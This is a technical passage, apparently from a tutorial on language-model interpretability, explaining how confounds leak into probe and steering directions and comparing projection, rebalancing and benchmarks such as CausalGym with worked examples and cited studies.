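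A chef who is "not sad" may be neutral rather than happy. If negated sentences express only 40% as much mood as affirmative ones, the difference of means becomes 30% shorter but keeps its direction. $w$ then contains the missing mood component as well as information about the words.

### New words, new patterns and confound-only pairs

After computing the direction, we test it on the word pairs and the sentence pattern that we set aside. A random split would make the test too easy, because a test sentence like "The nurse is now happy" would share its mood word and pattern with training sentences. Testing affirmative and negated sentences separately also helps, because a direction that only tracks words like "happy" ranks the affirmative sentences perfectly and the negated ones backwards.

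To find a confound that the held-out words share with the training words, we need pairs in which only the suspected confound changes, such as "The chef is now happy." and "The chef from next door is now happy." for length. Let $s(x)$ be a sentence's position along the direction, and let $x'$ be the edited version of $x$. The size of the leak is

$$C = \frac{\text{average of } s(x') - s(x)}{\text{average } s \text{ of happy sentences} - \text{average } s \text{ of sad sentences}}$$

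A value of 0 means the edit causes no net shift, and a value of 1 means it shifts the score as much as a change of mood does. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in this average, so we should also average their absolute sizes. Placebo edits, such as changing "chef" to "cook", show how much any small edit moves the score.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applied this measure to probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One concept was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, with their opinion of the food as the confound. Another was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the confound. For negative product reviews, Klein examined negation and first-person words such as "I" as separate confounds. Klein resampled the training data so that concept and confound matched in 90% of the examples.

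The probes' accuracy did not reliably indicate how much they relied on the confound. Among the Qwen probes for service that were statistically as accurate as the best one, editing only the opinion of the food shifted the score by 0.54 to 0.83 times the gap between good and bad service. For occupation, nearly all the probes had close to perfect accuracy, yet changing the gender shifted their scores by 0.09 to 0.42.

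A property that is unrelated to the concept in ordinary text can still leak into a direction if the template links the two. In product reviews, people use the first person about equally often whether the review is negative or positive (66% and 68%), while negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. Yet with the same artificial correlation in the training data, first-person edits typically shifted the score by 0.12 to 0.17, and negation edits by only 0.05 to 0.06.

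Pairs that differ only in a confound are hard to make. Two language models checked each edit and accepted only 58% of those for negation. In two further readings, language models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted edits had changed the opinion, its intensity or a fact, or had broken the text. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion stronger. "Not sad" and "happy" also differ in intensity, so a shift between them might reflect a real difference in mood.

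A shift can also occur when no confound has leaked into the direction. When Klein balanced the training data, the net shift for gender, negation and first-person words was at most 0.08 in magnitude, but for food it still reached 0.28 in Qwen. The directions for opinions of food and service had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, so an activation that moves along one also moves along the other.

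### Subtracting the confound's direction

If we can't rebuild the dataset, we can try to remove the confound from the finished vector. Let $\hat c$ be the confound's direction, scaled to length one. Projection subtracts the component of $v$ that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat c)\,\hat c$$

In the earlier example with happiness and length, the difference of means was $(0.6, 0.8)$, happiness was $(1, 0)$ and length was $(0, 1)$. Projecting out length leaves $(0.6, 0)$, which is shorter but points exactly towards happiness.

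This works because the two directions are at right angles. Now suppose that our estimate of the concept is already perfect, $v = (1, 0)$, and that the confound's direction is $\hat c = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so

$$v' = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

The new vector has length 0.8, and its cosine with the concept is $0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8$. Projection has turned a direction that matched the concept exactly about 37 degrees away from it. In general, if the cosine between concept and confound is $r$, projection lowers the cosine between such a direction and the concept from 1 to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. For the cosines between food and service, the result would be only 0.56 to 0.76.

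For steering, this causes an unwanted side effect. Adding $(0.64, -0.48)$ is the same as adding one unit of the concept and subtracting 0.6 units of the confound. If the concept is happiness and the confound is formality, the text would become happier but also less formal.

The projected vector may be the better choice for reading a concept from the model's activations. A one-unit change along the confound moves the score from $(1, 0)$ by 0.6 but doesn't change the score from $(0.64, -0.48)$. The projected vector therefore suits a researcher who wants a measurement unaffected by formality, but its changed angle makes it unsuitable for finding where the model represents happiness.

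The result also depends on how we estimate the confound direction $\hat c$. Pairs that differ only in the confound are suitable for this, as are the cells of a crossed design. If most of the negated sentences were sad, "affirmative minus negated" would also contain mood, and projecting it out would remove part of the mood direction we were looking for.

Sometimes no such pairs are available. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two groups of moments in a model's reasoning that differ in size and in where they occur. To remove leftover information about the question's subject and difficulty, it runs the questions alone through the model and projects out the directions in which their activations vary. The paper calls this a heuristic because the leftover information may not lie exactly in those directions.

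### Projection or rebalancing?

The table uses Klein's results to give a rough comparison of how far the confound-only edits shifted the scores in Qwen. The projected probes were trained on the skewed data after the confound's direction was removed. Klein chose among probes by how well they classified examples in which concept and confound disagree.

| Concept and confound | Skewed data, most accurate probe | Skewed data, projected probe | Balanced data, accurate probes |
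|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

Rebalancing did better than projection for food and service, which are hard to separate. For the other concepts, both methods left only small shifts. Projection reduced AUC only slightly, by an average of at most 0.007.

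Projection also worked well in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues described earlier, undoing the damage from the topic-skewed data, but it required knowing the topic direction. Their own method needs no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than other concepts' examples do. This gave a steering score of 0.543, not far below the 0.583 from projection, and a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

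For a templated dataset, rebalancing is usually the better choice, because the missing sentences are easy to generate and we don't have to estimate the confound's direction. Projection is more useful for existing text in which some combinations are rare. However, it removes only the directions we specify, while a crossed design removes everything that changes with the crossed confound alone.

### When the confound is the model's own answer

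Some combinations are missing because the model doesn't produce them. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied the second ("entailment") or contradicted it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model almost always answered "entailment" and recognized none of the 4,957 contradictions in one dataset.

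They then subtracted the average activation of failures from that of successes. The resulting vector can reflect a preference for one answer instead of any reasoning. Adding this vector only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%.

Yuan and Vlachos also added the vector to problems that the model already solved. Accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of 500 true entailments contradictions. Accuracy fell similarly, to 44.2%, when they replaced the difference of means with the direction in which the activations varied most. The vector worked fully when they added it only at the answer word, and not at all when they added it only during the written reasoning. On three other reasoning tests, raising the score of the target answer word gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. The vector apparently made the model prefer one answer without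 improving its reasoning.

A control with shuffled labels did not expose the problem, because a vector from randomly relabelled successes and failures also made the model answer "contradiction" every time. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the confound. Scaling every vector to length one may have contributed, since it would make a small chance imbalance between the random groups as large as a real difference. They also write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but this is inconsistent with the accompanying table, which lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at three lower strengths.

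Yuan and Vlachos name three possible repairs but report no results for any of them. We can still work out what each would require.

**Balancing the classes** requires examples of all four combinations of the true relation and the model's answer. If the combinations are equally common, subtracting failures from successes cancels both the relation and the answer, and leaves what correct answers have in common. But the model almost never answers "contradiction", so two of the four combinations have almost no examples. According to one passage of the paper, the successes were contradictions the model solved after seeing worked examples, and the failures were contradictions it missed without them. The true relation would then be the same in both groups, but the answers and prompts would still differ. Another passage, however, says that nearly all the successes were entailments.

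A model scores each possible next word using that word's output vector. One could therefore subtract from the steering vector its component along the difference between the output vectors for "contradiction" and "entailment". Yuan and Vlachos leave even measuring the cosine between this difference and their steering vector to future work. They steered at layer 13 of 16, so the remaining layers could still turn some other part of the vector into a preference for "contradiction" after this subtraction.

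**Swapping the labels** in half of the prompts, so that "A" means entailment in one half and contradiction in the other, stops the letter from predicting the answer's meaning. The closest measurements come from *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), which takes a direction for judging something correct or incorrect from prompts answered with "Yes" or "No" and applies it to prompts answered with letters. One unit of steering raised the score of the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39 with "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 with A and B, and by 0.46 with the meanings of A and B swapped.

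The two results with letters average 0.88, which estimates the effect of the answer's meaning. Half their difference, 0.42, is the push towards one letter regardless of its meaning. The Yes/No result of 2.39 may therefore be largely a preference for a particular word, although the model could also respond less strongly to letters in general. Halfway through the model, the two letter results were 0.61 and 0.49, so the push towards one letter was 0.06. Nine tenths of the way through, the effect with swapped letters was −0.16. Reading in a middle layer thus seems to reduce leakage from the answer word.

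Swapping labels doesn't guarantee unbiased steering. Tan and colleagues' vectors favoured one letter even though the letters were balanced in the training data. An answer's probability can also be a confound. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector for correct answers in Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability, right or wrong. Reversing the relation between correctness and probability in the source data almost reversed the vector. A dataset for correctness should therefore include many questions whose right answer is improbable. Li and Kim took a similar approach when they trained grammar probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

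### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which none of the tests on readings shows. The benchmark has 29 linguistic tasks, 28 of them adapted from an existing suite of grammar tests. Both sentences in a pair are grammatical, but they call for different next words. For example, "is" should follow "The author near the senators", and "are" should follow "The authors near the senators". A script generates new pairs by mixing subjects, prepositions and other parts from different examples.

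To test a direction $a$ of length one, they run both sentences through the model and give the first sentence's activation the position that the second has along $a$:

$$h' = h_1 + \big((h_2 - h_1) \cdot a\big)\,a$$

If the direction carries the subject's number, the model should now assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after the singular subject. The effect is the change in the log-odds of "are" over "is".

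They compared seven methods, each with 400 training examples per task. The most powerful was distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction that most effectively makes the model produce the desired word. A method this flexible might force any output, so Arora and colleagues added control tasks in which "is" and "are" became arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". These are the results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, averaged over all tasks:

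| Method | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Subtracting an intervention's effect on the control task can increase its score, because that effect can be negative. The difference of means had the third-largest effect in all nine Pythia models, and subtracting the control effect moved it ahead of DAS in the three largest.

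The control measures how easily a method can force arbitrary outputs, but it doesn't test for leaks from the template. The test pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs, so a confound that varies with the subject's number in training would also vary with it in the test. DAS had an effect even in a model with random weights, so a large effect alone doesn't show that a model has learned the feature.

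### The best probe is not the best steering vector

In *CausalGym*, a probe's direction changed the output more than the difference of means did. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker, compares a whole range of directions instead of a few methods. With $\delta$ for the difference of means and $\Sigma$ for the average covariance of the activations within each group, the range is

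$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns away from properties that vary a lot within both groups, because they make the groups overlap. If the difference of means is $(1, 0)$ and one property varies greatly along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the adjusted direction approaches $(0.64, -0.48)$, the same vector that projection produced. This direction is better for reading because the variation no longer affects the score. But adding it also changes the other property, which is a reason to expect a different vector to steer best.

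Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. This kept a direction from doing better just by disturbing the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was further from the difference of means than the best direction for steering. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. When they tested ten layers per model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

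For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the sentiment directions from long review excerpts and steered on shorter ones with an added closing phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third, so here too a difference between texts had looked like a property of the direction.

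The finding that heavily adjusted directions steer poorly agrees with *CausalGym*, where linear discriminant analysis, which applies the same adjustment in full, barely beat a random direction. The two studies seem to disagree about ordinary probes, but *CausalGym* swaps activation values between matched sentences, while Sadeghi and Becker add a fixed vector to the activations on natural text.

### What successful steering certifies

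Successful steering shows that adding a vector at a certain layer and strength changes the output, but the vector may contain more than the intended concept. For example, a vector that mixes happiness with length can still make text happier. Failed steering is also weak evidence against a vector, since one that steers badly may still be an excellent probe for the concept.

Steering also doesn't show that the model normally produces an activation like the steered one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied two function vectors, one for past tenses in a Qwen model and one for translation into Spanish in a Llama model. To work well, the vectors had to be 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without correct examples of the task. At the typical length, they had little effect. Copying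 the activation from a prompt with correct examples at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at all later layers. Shih and colleagues chose both cases because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

In an example of stronger evidence, they also trained a model to write down the current state of a small mathematical system after each move. They then changed the model's internal representation of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A general preference for one answer couldn't produce this pattern.

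To test a happiness vector, one could apply it to a story about a chef and then ask both "Is the chef cheerful?" and "Is the chef gloomy?" If steering changed the chef's mood in the model's representation, "yes" should become more likely for the first question and less likely for the second. A vector that only promotes "yes" would make it more likely for both. Unrelated questions can also reveal this bias. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its concept vectors did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.
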